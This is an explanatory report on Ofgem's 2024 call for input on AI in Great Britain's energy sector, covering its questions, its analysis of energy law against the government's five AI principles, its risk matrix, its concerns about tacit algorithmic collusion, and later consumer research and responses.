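# Ofgem's 2024 call for input on the use of AI in the energy sector

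## What Ofgem asked in April 2024, and why

On 4 April 2024 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published a call for input on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector. A call for input is an early request for views and evidence, before a regulator consults on a draft. Ofgem set out a first analysis of how energy rules apply to AI, proposed next steps, and asked anyone interested to answer twelve questions. Its initial view was that existing regulation adequately covered AI but that companies would benefit from guidance.

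The call closed on 17 May, a little over six weeks later. Ofgem's consultation page gives both dates and an overview of the proposals. Two law firms, Bird & Bird and Shakespeare Martineau, in *Ofgem's call for input on AI* (2024), give the publication date as 5 April instead, though the difference is unimportant. The website of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, has the full text, Ofgem's *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input* (2024), as a print of the survey stamped 5 April. *Member input sessions* announced that techUK was collecting its members' views for its own response.

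Ofgem wanted to hear from people and organisations in the energy sector that used AI or were considering it, and from the technology companies and developers that supply them. It particularly welcomed responses from consumer groups, charities and academics. Akshay Kaul, director-general of Ofgem's infrastructure unit, explained the reason for the call in *Ofgem*, City AM's newspaper report of the launch. He said AI had great potential for reaching net zero emissions, but Britain could not make use of it without a clear framework to protect consumers from misuse.

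### Ofgem and the rules it enforces

Ofgem, the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets, is a government department that no minister heads. The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority governs it, and the energy secretary appoints the Authority's non-executive members. Ofgem's *Forward Work Programme 2024/25* (2024) uses the two names interchangeably. Ofgem's remit covers England, Scotland and Wales.

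By statute, Ofgem's principal objective is to protect the interests of existing and future consumers. The duty to future consumers gives it a reason to approve, for example, a power line that pays for itself over decades. In the call, Ofgem said those interests included a secure supply of gas and electricity and support for the government's legal obligation to reach net zero by 2050. The current wording, in Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), adds sustainable economic growth. According to the UK government, Ofgem must also have regard to strategic priorities that ministers set out in a policy statement.

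The rules come in layers. Acts of Parliament, chiefly the Gas Act 1986 and the Electricity Act 1989, are at the top, along with competition law and regulations on wholesale trading and on the security of networks and information systems. Under the Electricity Act, a company needs a licence or an exemption to carry on certain activities, such as supplying electricity. The licence is the second layer. Its conditions bind the company (the "licensee"), and one of them obliges a supplier to treat its household customers fairly. Licensees must also comply with industry codes, which are detailed agreements among many companies on network access and market rules. Ofgem's guidance is the lowest layer and helps licensees understand what the binding rules require.

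Wholesale energy traders must register but do not need a licence. Technical standards, such as those of the British Standards Institution, are outside Ofgem's remit, though many energy companies seek certification to them. Most firms that build AI are also outside its remit. A software company does not need an energy licence to sell a forecasting tool to a network operator, and Ofgem can influence the tool mainly through the operator that uses it. There was therefore some reason to invite developers to respond.

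### The white paper and its five principles

Ofgem did not choose its starting point. In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had published a white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), with five principles for the use of AI in every part of the economy:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work securely, safely and reliably throughout their life cycle, with continual identification and management of risks.
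- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** Transparency means giving the relevant people appropriate information about a system, for example when a company uses it and for what purpose. Explainability is the extent to which those people can get at and understand the way the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
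- **Accountability and governance.** There should be effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, and it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

DSIT gave these principles no legal force, arguing that new statutory requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. It also rejected a single AI regulator, which it said would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing expert regulators. Much of its case was that the same technology can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and that a regulator that knows the industry is better placed to tell the difference. In an example close to Ofgem's field, DSIT said it would make no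 sense to class all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk when some of it only spots superficial scratches on machinery.

Some regulators told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. DSIT accepted that it might have to go further, and expected eventually to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that such a duty was unnecessary.

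Ofgem could enforce licence conditions and the legislation within its remit, but not "fairness" or "explainability" as such. It therefore had to work out how far those conditions and laws already expressed the five principles. The first questions in the call are about this.

Ofgem defined AI somewhat more broadly than DSIT had. DSIT's definition rested on two characteristics, adaptivity (the system infers patterns from data, often in ways people cannot easily follow) and autonomy (it can make decisions without a person's ongoing control). Ofgem used the definition from the government's National Cyber Security Centre, which covers computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. Ofgem expressly included rule-based systems, which need not be adaptive or very autonomous.

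### The February 2024 request

The timing of the call owes much to a government deadline. In February 2024, DSIT announced in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the white paper consultation, that ministers had written to thirteen regulators, including Ofgem, to ask for an update on their strategic approach to AI by 30 April. The letter to Ofgem came jointly from DSIT and the energy department, according to Phillips in *Ofgem's Strategic Approach to AI in the Energy Sector*.

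DSIT encouraged each regulator to cover the steps it was taking in line with the white paper, the AI risks in its sector and its response to them, how its skills and structures compared with what it needed, and its plans for the next twelve months. Ofgem was already working on an AI strategy by then. It also expected DSIT's Office for AI to measure how well Ofgem guided the energy sector.

Ofgem opened the call 26 days before the deadline for its strategic approach and closed it 17 days after. In the call, Ofgem undertook to use the proposed recommendations in a strategy that it would publish by the end of April, while respondents could still comment on them. Early replies might have influenced the strategy, but replies sent in May could only affect later work, chiefly the guidance.

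### What the taskforce did beforehand

Ofgem's internal AI taskforce prepared the call through a "discovery programme". It compared the five principles with energy law and regulation, and gathered examples of AI in use, including innovation projects funded under the RIIO price controls, which limit what network companies may earn. It also drew up a risk matrix, drafted recommendations, and planned for the statutory duty that DSIT had said might follow.

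On 13 December 2023 the taskforce held a workshop with Citizens Advice, the Energy Ombudsman, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Financial Conduct Authority. Together they developed a "rich picture" of how the energy sector might use AI, including the opportunities and difficulties. Ofgem drew particular attention to the difficulty of noticing when an AI system treats customers unfairly. Engineers can build in ways to detect that a system controlling equipment has failed, but unfairness is hard even to define precisely enough to look for.

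A second workshop, on 21 February 2024, dealt with accountability. Participants considered what each party involved in an AI system should answer for, from the company's board to its suppliers and the regulator. They said the board should have ultimate oversight, managers should understand the system's important risks and biases, project teams should set clear goals and document their work, and suppliers should keep records of where their data came from. They also said the regulator should set clear expectations and put them into guidance. One suggestion was that companies appoint a board member with expertise in AI, ethics and the consumer interest.

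Ofgem published the call for input before its workshops had covered all five principles. It planned a further workshop on safety, security and robustness, and had only just started research into what consumers think of AI.

### The proposed recommendations

Ofgem grouped its recommendations under three themes. Nearly all of them are undertakings about its own conduct.

**Collaboration**

- Work with the Office for AI and with regulators whose remits run across the economy: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Health and Safety Executive.
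- Continue to work closely with other stakeholders.
- Set up an AI Best Practice Cross Industry Forum of institutions, standards bodies, technology companies and energy stakeholders, to keep Ofgem informed of new developments and of ways to reduce risk.

**Addressing regulatory issues**

- Consider whether AI could lead to collusion in energy markets, in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority and with energy regulators abroad.
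- Make sure that UK and international regulators consider how British rules on AI fit with those of other markets.
- Consider whether new regulatory tools are needed, such as an AI sandbox (a controlled setting for trying out systems).
- Consider who is liable when AI passes through a long supply chain.

**Sector support**

- Develop guidance for the sector, either as a stand-alone document, as additions to existing guidance, or both. Ofgem expected this to keep formal intervention to a minimum.

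Every item under the second theme contains the word "consider". Ofgem did not propose a new licence condition or offer draft wording for the guidance, so a respondent who agreed with the list was agreeing to very little. Bird & Bird said at the time that, despite Ofgem's reassurance about existing regulation, considerable work remained on collusion, liability, the supply chain and sustainability. The recommendations do not mention sustainability by name, although Ofgem asked in question 9 whether the sector needed guidance on it.

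### The twelve questions

Ofgem attached the questions to the chapters of its analysis and asked for a yes or no answer to each question. Seven more questions followed, about the respondent's details and how easy the survey was to use.

| No. | What Ofgem asked | Who was invited to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you agree with the approach to finding how existing law and regulation capture the five principles? | Those who disagreed |
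| 2 | Do you agree with the initial findings on the problems of applying the principles in energy? | Those who disagreed |
| 3 | Do you have examples of AI uses in energy, in Britain or elsewhere, that Ofgem left out? | Those who answered yes |
| 4 | Do you agree with the factors that could inhibit the adoption of AI? | Those who disagreed |
| 5 | Do you agree with the proposed approach to evaluating risk? | Those who disagreed |
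| 6 | Do you agree with how Ofgem evaluated risks to consumers? | Those who disagreed |
| 7 | Do you agree with how it evaluated risks in the market? | Those who disagreed |
| 8 | Do you agree with how it evaluated risks at company level? | No text box in the surviving copy |
| 9 | Do you agree with the outline of sustainability risks and the need for guidance on them? | Those who disagreed |
| 10 | Do you agree with the proposed recommendations? | Those who disagreed |
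| 11 | Are there issues that the recommendations do not cover? | Those who answered yes |
| 12 | Should some recommendations and issues take priority over others? | Everyone |

In eight of the twelve questions, Ofgem asked for reasons only from people who disagreed. This can make sense at an early stage, because an objection gives the regulator something to correct. Each question belonged to one chapter, so Ofgem could see which part of the analysis respondents objected to. In questions 3 and 11, Ofgem asked directly about omissions. The survey also recorded each respondent's type, such as licensee, charity or technology company, so Ofgem could check whether, for example, consumer bodies and suppliers had answered question 6 differently.

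A "yes" doesn't show why a respondent agreed. A large network company might agree with the risk method because it has used something similar for years, and a small supplier because it has never thought about the matter, but their answers would look identical. Respondents could also say yes with one click but were asked to explain a no, which probably tilts the count towards agreement. And because the respondents chose themselves, even a lopsided result would be weak evidence of opinion in the sector as a whole.

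Several questions also combined separate matters. Question 10 covered the whole list of recommendations, so someone who wanted guidance but thought a sandbox a waste of money could not answer accurately. In question 9, respondents had to accept or reject the description of the risks and the need for guidance together. Under question 1, Ofgem wrote that it was particularly interested in how far licence obligations capture the principles, directly or indirectly, but it did not invite respondents who broadly agreed with the approach to discuss this. The missing box at question 8 may only be an error in the copy, but a bare yes or no is of almost no use on the subjects it covered, which were governance, redress, safety and cyber security.

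Respondents could leave questions blank and did not have to keep to the answer boxes. Citizens Advice, the consumer advice charity, set out its views at length in a separate document, *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input response*.

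## Ofgem's own analysis of the rules, uses and risks

Ofgem's AI taskforce did the analysis in the call through desk research, and Ofgem published it as initial findings for respondents to test.

### How energy law matched the principles

Ofgem checked whether each of the government's five AI principles matched existing rules in licence conditions and in energy, competition, consumer protection and cyber legislation. It called a match "direct" if a rule corresponds outright to the principle, and "indirect" if a rule captures it only in a roundabout way. It treated transparency and explainability as one principle but reached a different result for each.

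| Principle | Direct match | Indirect match | Difficulties Ofgem noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | No | Yes | Duties along the supply chain; overlap with health and safety law |
| Transparency | Yes | No | What to disclose about a system's design and deployment |
| Explainability | No | No | How a system works and which factors influence its decisions |
| Fairness | Yes | No | Tacit collusion; overlap with data protection, equality and human rights law |
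| Accountability and governance | No | Yes | Responsibility, liability and records for audit |
| Contestability and redress | Yes | No | Whether consumers know the routes to redress; overlap with other regimes |

Ofgem matched DSIT's fairness principle mainly to two conditions of the electricity supply licence. Condition 0 requires suppliers to treat household customers fairly, and condition 0A requires the same for microbusinesses (very small firms). Both set standards for how a supplier behaves, provides information and handles customer service. Condition 0 also covers how a supplier identifies customers in vulnerable situations and responds to their needs. Neither condition mentions AI, but Ofgem counted the match as direct because both aim at the same result as the principle. If a supplier's AI model set repayment plans that treated customers unfairly, the supplier would be in breach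 just as if its staff had set them.

DSIT's principle also covers unfair market outcomes. Ofgem pointed to the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position; its own power under the Enterprise Act 2002 to study a market or refer it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); and REMIT, the rules on conduct in wholesale energy trading. Licences for other activities, such as distribution and generation, prohibit discrimination. The protection for business customers had a small gap. Ofgem described the two supply conditions as covering non-domestic customers generally, but in the UK government's *Standard conditions of electricity supply licence*, consolidated to January 2024, the title of condition 0A mentions only microbusinesses.

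Condition 4A, on operational capability, requires a supplier to maintain robust internal systems and processes, identify and reduce likely harm to consumers, and keep sufficient control over the assets it needs to run its business, including IT. The supplier can choose whatever IT it likes. Ofgem reasoned that the condition indirectly captures the accountability principle if sufficient control over an AI system amounts to effective governance and accountability. Condition 4C, which requires fit and proper people in senior posts, has a similar effect if fit management amounts to effective oversight.

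Ofgem itself raised both of those conditions and did not settle either. A supplier may control its software, in that it can switch it off or replace it, and still have nobody who is accountable for the software's decisions.

Ofgem worked through only these two examples, both from electricity supply. Other licences cover the networks, where a failure could do more damage.

### Whether existing regulation was adequate

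Ofgem concluded from its initial review that existing regulation was adequate to cover the use of AI. The clearest reason to doubt this is that explainability has neither a direct nor an indirect match in Ofgem's own table. Technical standards did not fill the gap. The British Standards Institution listed relevant standards for the call in March 2024, and the only one with explainability in its title was still a draft.

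Ofgem answered this kind of objection by noting that much of energy regulation is outcomes-based, meaning that it sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company decide how. The rules therefore apply whatever technology a company uses, and a supplier that treats customers unfairly is in breach whether the cause is a neural network, a spreadsheet or a careless member of staff. In Ofgem's view, the alternative was prescriptive rules that would have to allow for every eventuality, which is very difficult while the technology is still developing.

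Rules that focus on outcomes and ignore how they are reached work well for fairness, but they tend to miss explainability, which depends on how a system works. This hardly matters for some systems. A network operator can check a solar forecast against the next day's output without knowing how the model produced it. Explainability matters more when a supplier's model puts a customer on a worse payment plan, because without an explanation neither the customer nor Ofgem can easily tell whether the decision was sound or broke the rules.

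Ofgem said it appeared to have sufficient powers to address important AI risks "when detected", but acknowledged that it might have difficulty detecting breaches under current approaches. This assessment of its powers therefore leaves open how often Ofgem would learn of a reason to use them. Ofgem also accepted that energy regulation does not fully capture every risk, since some fall under equality, human rights or health and safety law. According to City AM, it would look at "tougher, statutory options" if its powers could not keep pace with the most advanced general-purpose AI.

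### Uses of AI in 2024

Ofgem sorted the uses it had found by how close they were to everyday operation. As of April 2024 the list was:

- **Live:** customer service, assistance for workers, forecasts of renewable generation, detection of cyber threats, maintenance scheduling, and better "digital twins" (computer models of physical equipment).
- **In projects:** network and workforce planning, resilience analysis, prediction of faults and downtime, automated inspection, asset registers, catastrophe modelling, long-term and local network forecasts, balancing of supply and demand, smart grids, identification of vulnerable customers, and wildfire detection.
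- **Future:** predictive maintenance, autonomous energy trading, AI agents that act for consumers, and AI in internet-connected devices. Ofgem added artificial general intelligence and quantum AI, which it did not regard as uses in themselves but expected to make many others possible.

The list is a rough guide, because "live" meant in use in the UK or overseas and Ofgem did not say how many companies used each application. It also listed predictive maintenance as a future use, but wrote elsewhere in the call that AI was already detecting equipment failures before they occurred. City AM reported that most UK suppliers used AI in customer-facing services, and that all the owners of transmission and distribution networks were starting to introduce it.

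Ofgem found that companies were quickly putting simple uses of AI into operation if a failure would do little harm and they either had the data or could build on a foundation model (a large, ready-trained model that developers adapt to many tasks). Foundation models had made AI much easier to adopt than five years earlier, when a company needed scarce specialists, hard-to-get data and a lot of computing power. But these models also produce false information, so Ofgem wanted a knowledgeable person to check their output wherever it could affect consumers.

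Complex uses, with more at stake and less data, faced significant obstacles. Ofgem thought the most valuable of these were uses that run across the whole energy system. Its example was better forecasting of solar power, which lets the system operator keep fewer fossil-fuelled generators running in reserve. Ofgem said this might already have reduced carbon emissions. Uses on this scale need data from the whole system, but often the data did not exist, was too inaccurate to use, or came in forms that different organisations could not combine. Ofgem was trying to improve the data through its Data Best Practice Guidance, but warned that poor data was likely to block valuable uses unless the problem was addressed.

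The diagnosis is plausible, but Ofgem did not estimate what the blocked uses would be worth, and in its one example the data was good enough. Ofgem also said almost nothing in this chapter about other obstacles. A company could also hesitate because it is unclear who is liable when an AI system fails, a problem Ofgem had raised in its legal analysis.

### The risk matrix

Ofgem treated risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how serious its consequences are. Companies were to locate their system in a sixteen-cell matrix.

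| Likelihood of failure | Minor inconvenience to small numbers of people | Significant inconvenience to a large number | Major inconvenience to most people | Effect on personal safety or fundamental rights, or significant risk to national security or infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under normal conditions | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Expected some of the time | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
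| Not likely under normal conditions | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Possible but very unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Ofgem says autonomous, complex and adaptive systems are more likely to fail and belong higher in the table, particularly if their surroundings change quickly. Rule-based, transparent or explainable systems belong lower. Companies therefore had some incentive to prefer an explainable model, even though Ofgem had found no rule that required one.

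The worked example is an AI system that helps to balance supply and demand on the national grid. Its failure could make the grid unstable and cause a power cut, which Ofgem called a high or very high risk, depending on the consequence. The matrix only partly supports this. If engineers have made a failure very unlikely, the risk is medium if the power cut would be a major inconvenience to most people, and high if it would be a significant risk to infrastructure. A national power cut could reasonably go in either column. Ofgem's description is correct for the next row up, where failure is "not likely under normal conditions" and the two ratings are high and very high.

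Ofgem also advised companies to limit the damage, for example by designing the system so that a failure affects fewer customers. This advice follows from the matrix. In the last column the rating is at least high however rare the failure, so a company can lower the rating only by reducing the consequences. If it reduces them to significant inconvenience for a large number of people, a very unlikely failure counts as low risk.

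Ofgem set no numerical thresholds for its risk ratings. A "large number" of people could mean a town or several million households, and Ofgem did not say over what period a failure should be "very unlikely". For example, a billing system might get one bill in 100,000 slightly wrong. Its risk rating would be low if the supplier considered a single bill, but high if it considered a whole year, when it would send millions of bills and should expect errors. Two careful companies could therefore rate the same software very differently. Ofgem also did not specify precautions for each rating, asking only that companies manage risk in proportion. This gives companies room for judgement, as Ofgem intended, but makes their ratings hard to compare.

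### Unfair treatment of consumers

Ofgem thought that AI could improve service and help companies spot unfair outcomes, but that if companies used it badly it could exclude some customers or discriminate against them. Its suggestions for good practice included protecting personal data, training models on representative data, testing for unintended consequences and explaining why AI was better for the job than another technology. It also suggested that companies be open with customers from the start about how they use AI and customers' data, and about any chance to opt out. Ofgem described this openness as a kind of social contract, which might go beyond what the law requires, though Ofgem could not enforce any part that did.

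The chapter has few concrete cases and does not discuss any particular tariff, debt decision or payment plan. Examples would have helped, because Ofgem found unfairness hard to define and recognise. Ofgem also did not place unfair treatment in the risk matrix. Unlawful discrimination would presumably count as an effect on fundamental rights, and so would rate as high or very high even if it were rare. Citizens Advice took up fairness in its response.

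### Tacit collusion in energy markets

At the market level, Ofgem was mainly concerned with tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high together without any agreement or contact. It relied on *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a background paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Normally a company that cuts its price can win customers before its rivals react. Pricing algorithms can watch rivals constantly and respond at once, so a price cut gains little and companies have less reason to try one. The OECD concluded that, of the market features that raise competition concerns, algorithms had most changed transparency and how often companies interact.

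Ofgem also cited the 2010 "Flash Crash" in financial markets, which is a poor illustration of companies holding prices up together. The crash was a case of instability, in which share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes.

Some of the remedies Ofgem listed would apply after harm had occurred. A market study can lead to non-binding recommendations, and a market investigation can impose changes to company behaviour or market structure. More interventionist options were to adapt merger control, to audit models, algorithms, data and decisions, and to reconsider how the law treats agreement and tacit collusion. Ofgem did not choose among these options, and it warned that intervention could itself damage competition.

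The Competition Act prohibits agreements and concerted practices, but algorithms that have each learned separately to keep prices high may not involve either. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes how the CMA may still be able to remedy the problem through a market investigation, without proving that the companies had reached any understanding. So for this kind of unfair market outcome, Ofgem's "direct" match depends heavily on somebody noticing the problem and opening an investigation. The CMA now actively screens markets for algorithmic collusion, which should help.

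Evidence that algorithms collude comes mostly from theory and simulation. The CMA cites only a few studies of real markets and finds no overall consensus. It also mentions research in which larger and more varied groups of AI agents were less likely to collude.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested the idea on a simulated power network with seven nodes and four generators. A learning algorithm did the bidding for each generator. It could see its own output and profit and the prices across the network, but not its rivals' bids. High profits alone do not prove collusion, so the researchers also looked for other signs:

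- whether rivals punish a generator that starts to compete aggressively, and later relent;
- whether prices fall when the algorithms have little memory and give little weight to future profit;
- whether a generator that breaks ranks gains at first but ends up worse off.

In some cases the algorithms sustained outcomes above the competitive level, with signs of tacit collusion, though nobody had instructed them to collude. In others, profits were high, but this was not necessarily a sign of collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted a test network whose designers had built it to allow strong collusion. Their result makes Ofgem's concern credible for electricity, but does not show how likely collusion is in Britain's market.

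Ofgem also said that companies may have to reconcile British principles with more prescriptive foreign rules, because Britain trades electricity with Europe through interconnectors and buys AI services from abroad.

### Company governance, redress and cyber security

Ofgem proposed familiar controls for companies that use AI: testing, control over changes, regular internal audits, good records, and board-level oversight of risks and of a model's shortcomings. For safety, it relied on established engineering practice, such as the international standard IEC 61508 for systems whose failure could endanger people. It considered robust safeguards much harder to build for AI that analyses markets or deals with customers, and for those uses it suggested prototypes, monitoring after launch and attention to early signs of harm.

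Ofgem considered the existing routes to redress adequate. In its view, companies should be able to reverse a decision and pay compensation where necessary, and their contracts with AI suppliers should provide for this. But a customer who does not know that a model made a decision may never think to challenge it, and Ofgem listed consumers' awareness of redress as a difficulty. In April 2026 ministers promised households faster redress in the UK government's *Ofgem transformed to strengthen protections for energy consumers*, as part of a general reform that was not a response to AI.

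Ofgem thought AI could automate some cyber defences at fairly low cost, but that attackers could also use it, or could disrupt energy supplies by targeting a company's AI systems. It proposed to deal with this within its existing work on cyber resilience. It was also working with partners on a joint approach across sectors, because other industries that control physical equipment face similar problems. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

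### Energy and water use

The figures Ofgem gave on sustainability are for AI worldwide. It gave an estimate that global demand for AI may require withdrawing 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, around half of what the UK withdraws in a year. It also cited a prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2025 AI would probably consume more energy than the human workforce unless companies adopted sustainable practices.

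Neither figure shows how much energy or water British energy companies use for AI, and a small forecasting model needs far less of both than a large language model. Water "withdrawal" also includes water that later returns to its source. Ofgem said AI can also bring savings, for example by shifting electricity use away from peak hours, but it did not estimate those either. It noted that a company's choice of data centre and the way it trains its models affect how much energy and water it uses, and asked companies to explain clearly why AI was worth using instead of another technology.

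## What respondents and consumers told Ofgem

Very little of what respondents told Ofgem is public. On its consultation page, Ofgem does not name any respondents, say how many there were or summarise their views. Ofgem's main page for the call has no responses on it either.

No summary has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist. In its May 2025 guidance, Ofgem listed the call among the steps it had taken and gave the dates, but did not describe the replies there. The chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, thanked stakeholders for their "valued input", which could refer to any stage of the work. The guidance's five appendices cover legal obligations, standards, supply chains, data and cyber security.

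Ofgem had not promised to publish anything. Among the next steps in the call, it said it would assess the outcome and adapt its approach if necessary. The surviving copy of the form doesn't ask for consent to publication, which may be partly why no responses appeared. For its next consultation, on the draft guidance, Ofgem published a list of respondents, a summary and the responses it had permission to release on its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* page. That list doesn't show who responded to the call, since an organisation that commented on the draft may not have answered the earlier call.

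The public record therefore does not show how the yes and no answers to the twelve questions split, or whether most respondents agreed with Ofgem that existing regulation was adequate.

### The responses that can be traced

Citizens Advice replied on 17 May 2024, the last day, according to its *Our Energy consultation responses*. The charity concentrated on fairness and ethics, and on how AI had affected consumers with protected characteristics in other markets. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on these nine attributes, which include age, disability, race and sex. Citizens Advice described the impact as "proven".

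Evidence of this kind was useful to Ofgem, whose own chapter on consumers had few concrete examples. It is less certain how well the evidence applies to energy, because an insurer can quote every customer a different price, whereas in 2024 most British households were on tariffs limited by Ofgem's price cap. Unfair treatment from an energy supplier's use of AI is probably more likely in debt collection, payment plans and customer service than in the basic price.

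Citizens Advice also argued for "consumer duty style regulation". The term comes from the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority introduced for financial firms in July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, monitor the outcomes those customers get, and be able to show the regulator their evidence. Citizens Advice thought this type of regulation could keep pace with technical advances and adequately monitor the effect of AI.

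Ofgem could say that its existing rules already provide the first benefit, since they apply to any technology. The second would be a bigger change. Ofgem had acknowledged that it might have difficulty detecting breaches, and a consumer duty would make suppliers look for unfair results themselves. For example, a supplier might have to compare how often its software refuses a payment plan to disabled customers and to everyone else. Suppliers would still miss some unfair results, because one that does not record its customers' ethnicity cannot easily make the same comparison for ethnic groups, and a company that checks its own work has some reason not to be thorough.

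The charity's last two points were about AI's likely effect on access to redress, and about consumer advocates, who it said could help in "levelling the playing field". A consumer advocate is an organisation that represents consumers in dealings with companies, regulators and government. Citizens Advice had an interest here, as it is the statutory advocate for energy consumers in England and Wales. But its argument is reasonable, because a customer usually sees only the decision about their own account, while an advocate that hears from thousands of people may notice that the same software has made the same mistake many times.

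Energy UK, the energy industry's trade association, also responded. Its members supply more than 95% of the energy for 28 million homes, so its reply presumably reflected the views of much of the industry that Ofgem regulates. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025), its response to the later consultation, Energy UK welcomed Ofgem's focus on AI "in line with" what it had said in 2024. The detailed criticisms in that document may or may not resemble its 2024 reply, because they concern a draft that Ofgem had not yet published at the time of the call.

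While the call was open, techUK said it would be "forming a response" consistent with its other positions on AI, but it is unclear whether it sent one. Network companies, individual suppliers, technology firms and universities may well have replied too, though Ofgem's pages for the call do not show it.

Only Citizens Advice's points can be matched to Ofgem's questions. Its point about fairness relates to question 6, on risks to consumers, and its point about redress to question 8, on risks at company level. Its case for a consumer duty is relevant to question 1, on how far existing rules capture the AI principles, and to questions 10 and 11, on the recommendations and what they left out, because Ofgem had not proposed such a duty. This does not show that Citizens Advice ticked "no" to any of these questions. Energy UK's general welcome does not answer a particular question, and the two organisations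 are not known to have raised any specific theme in common.

A count of self-selected replies would have been of limited use anyway. A regulator can learn from such replies about arguments and cases it had overlooked, and one good submission may be enough for that. The greater loss is that outsiders cannot see which objections Ofgem received, so they cannot judge how well it dealt with them.

### Separate research with consumers

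Ofgem had said in the call that it would study consumers' attitudes separately, and in June 2024 it commissioned the research company Thinks Insight and Strategy to do this. The findings are in Ofgem's *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024), which is dated September but was published in December alongside the draft guidance.

Some coverage confused this research with the call. Current±, an energy news website, reported it as the findings of "a consumer call for input", and Whittaker's *Consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, described it as a public consultation. The research was neither, since its workshops began on 4 June, more than two weeks after the call had closed, and members of the public could not send in their views. The call had twelve questions and the research had twelve scenarios, which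 probably added to the confusion.

Thinks held three two-hour workshops between 4 and 12 June, in Watford, in Wrexham and online for people in Scotland. Each had twelve household energy customers. Beforehand, participants completed a short task about their views of AI and what it was like when an organisation treated them fairly or unfairly. In the workshops, they split into smaller groups by age and digital confidence and discussed the advantages and drawbacks of each scenario. This deliberative method gives people information and time to think before they settle on a view, which suits a subject that most participants had heard of but few understood.

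The 36 participants included 14 on the Priority Services Register, which gives extra help to customers in vulnerable situations, ten with a long-term health condition and nine who were financially vulnerable. People like these are unlikely to answer a regulator's technical survey, so the call for input would mostly have missed them. Small groups can show what worries people and why, but not how many people in Britain share the worry, and Ofgem describes the findings as "indicative only".

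Even this caution may not be enough for the comparisons between age groups. The report often contrasts younger participants with those who were older or less confident with technology. But only two of the 36 were aged 70 or over, and only six had low digital confidence, against 28 with high confidence. A finding about "older" consumers may be based on a few people in their fifties and sixties. The sample also included no business customers.

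### Which uses people accepted

Participants generally considered AI in the energy sector inevitable and broadly acceptable. They trusted energy companies with it about as much as they trusted any large company, and many found it reassuring that the sector is regulated. They became more selective when discussing particular uses.

| Scenario | General reaction | Main condition or worry |
|---|---|---|
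| Asking about a bill, or about other tariffs | Acceptable | A person should take over anything complicated |
| Seeking financial support, or making a complaint | Mostly unsuitable for AI | Too complex and emotional |
| A chatbot that classifies a customer as vulnerable | Cautious | Wrong classifications and false claims |
| Contesting a bill that AI calculated | Most were open to it | A person should check the dispute and take responsibility |
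| A smart meter that gives advice on energy use | Younger participants were comfortable, some older ones reluctant | Distrust of smart meters in general |
| Automated emails, and personalised energy plans | Acceptable | Human checks, data protection and a way to opt out |
| AI in the running of a smart grid | Readily accepted | Hacking or failure |
| Home devices that respond to changing prices | Generally positive | The customer must be able to override them |
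| Virtual energy audits and advice on sustainability | Favourable | Privacy and a way to opt out |

Participants judged the scenarios mainly by the benefits to customers, which ranked first among the six factors they used. The level of risk ranked fourth, and benefits to the energy sector ranked last. Many suspected that companies would use AI just to cut their own costs.

Participants objected to AI handling complaints partly because they contacted suppliers only about difficult problems. Most thought they could deal with simple ones themselves. They also wanted a person to acknowledge the complaint, and considered it disrespectful to be passed to a machine. A few, however, liked the idea of discussing money with a chatbot because they would not feel judged.

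Participants had mixed opinions on using AI to identify vulnerable customers. They saw an advantage in finding those who were reluctant to ask for help, but they worried about the consequences of a mistake, for instance if the system overlooked somebody who needed support. Current± gave a less mixed account, reporting that participants did not think AI should be used for anything that involved classifying customers as vulnerable. Ofgem had already listed the identification of vulnerable customers among the AI projects under way in the sector.

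Participants cared most about control inside the home. In the scenario on changing prices, an AI system turns down the thermostat and delays appliances that use a lot of energy when demand is high. Participants liked the possible savings but insisted on being able to overrule the system. One parent in Wales kept the heating on a timer because of a son's autism and did not want anything else to interfere with it. Participants did not expect to be able to opt out of AI in the networks, where individual choice would hardly be possible.

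### Human oversight and redress

Participants thought AI could not be accountable for its own output, so a person had to be. If a customer disputed a bill that AI had calculated, participants wanted the company to accept that the figures might be wrong, have a person check them, and let the customer deal with a human agent. One participant suggested that somebody should look at any drastically higher bill before the company sent it.

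Most younger participants were not very worried about redress. They assumed that suppliers would have the usual checks, and some had got a wrong bill corrected, though it took effort. Older and less digitally confident participants feared that a company would treat AI-generated figures as beyond dispute, and that they would need hard evidence to show the figures were wrong. Access to redress is a concern in both the research and the Citizens Advice response. This gives some reason to doubt Ofgem's view that the existing routes are adequate, since they are of little use to a customer who doesn't complain because they expect to lose.

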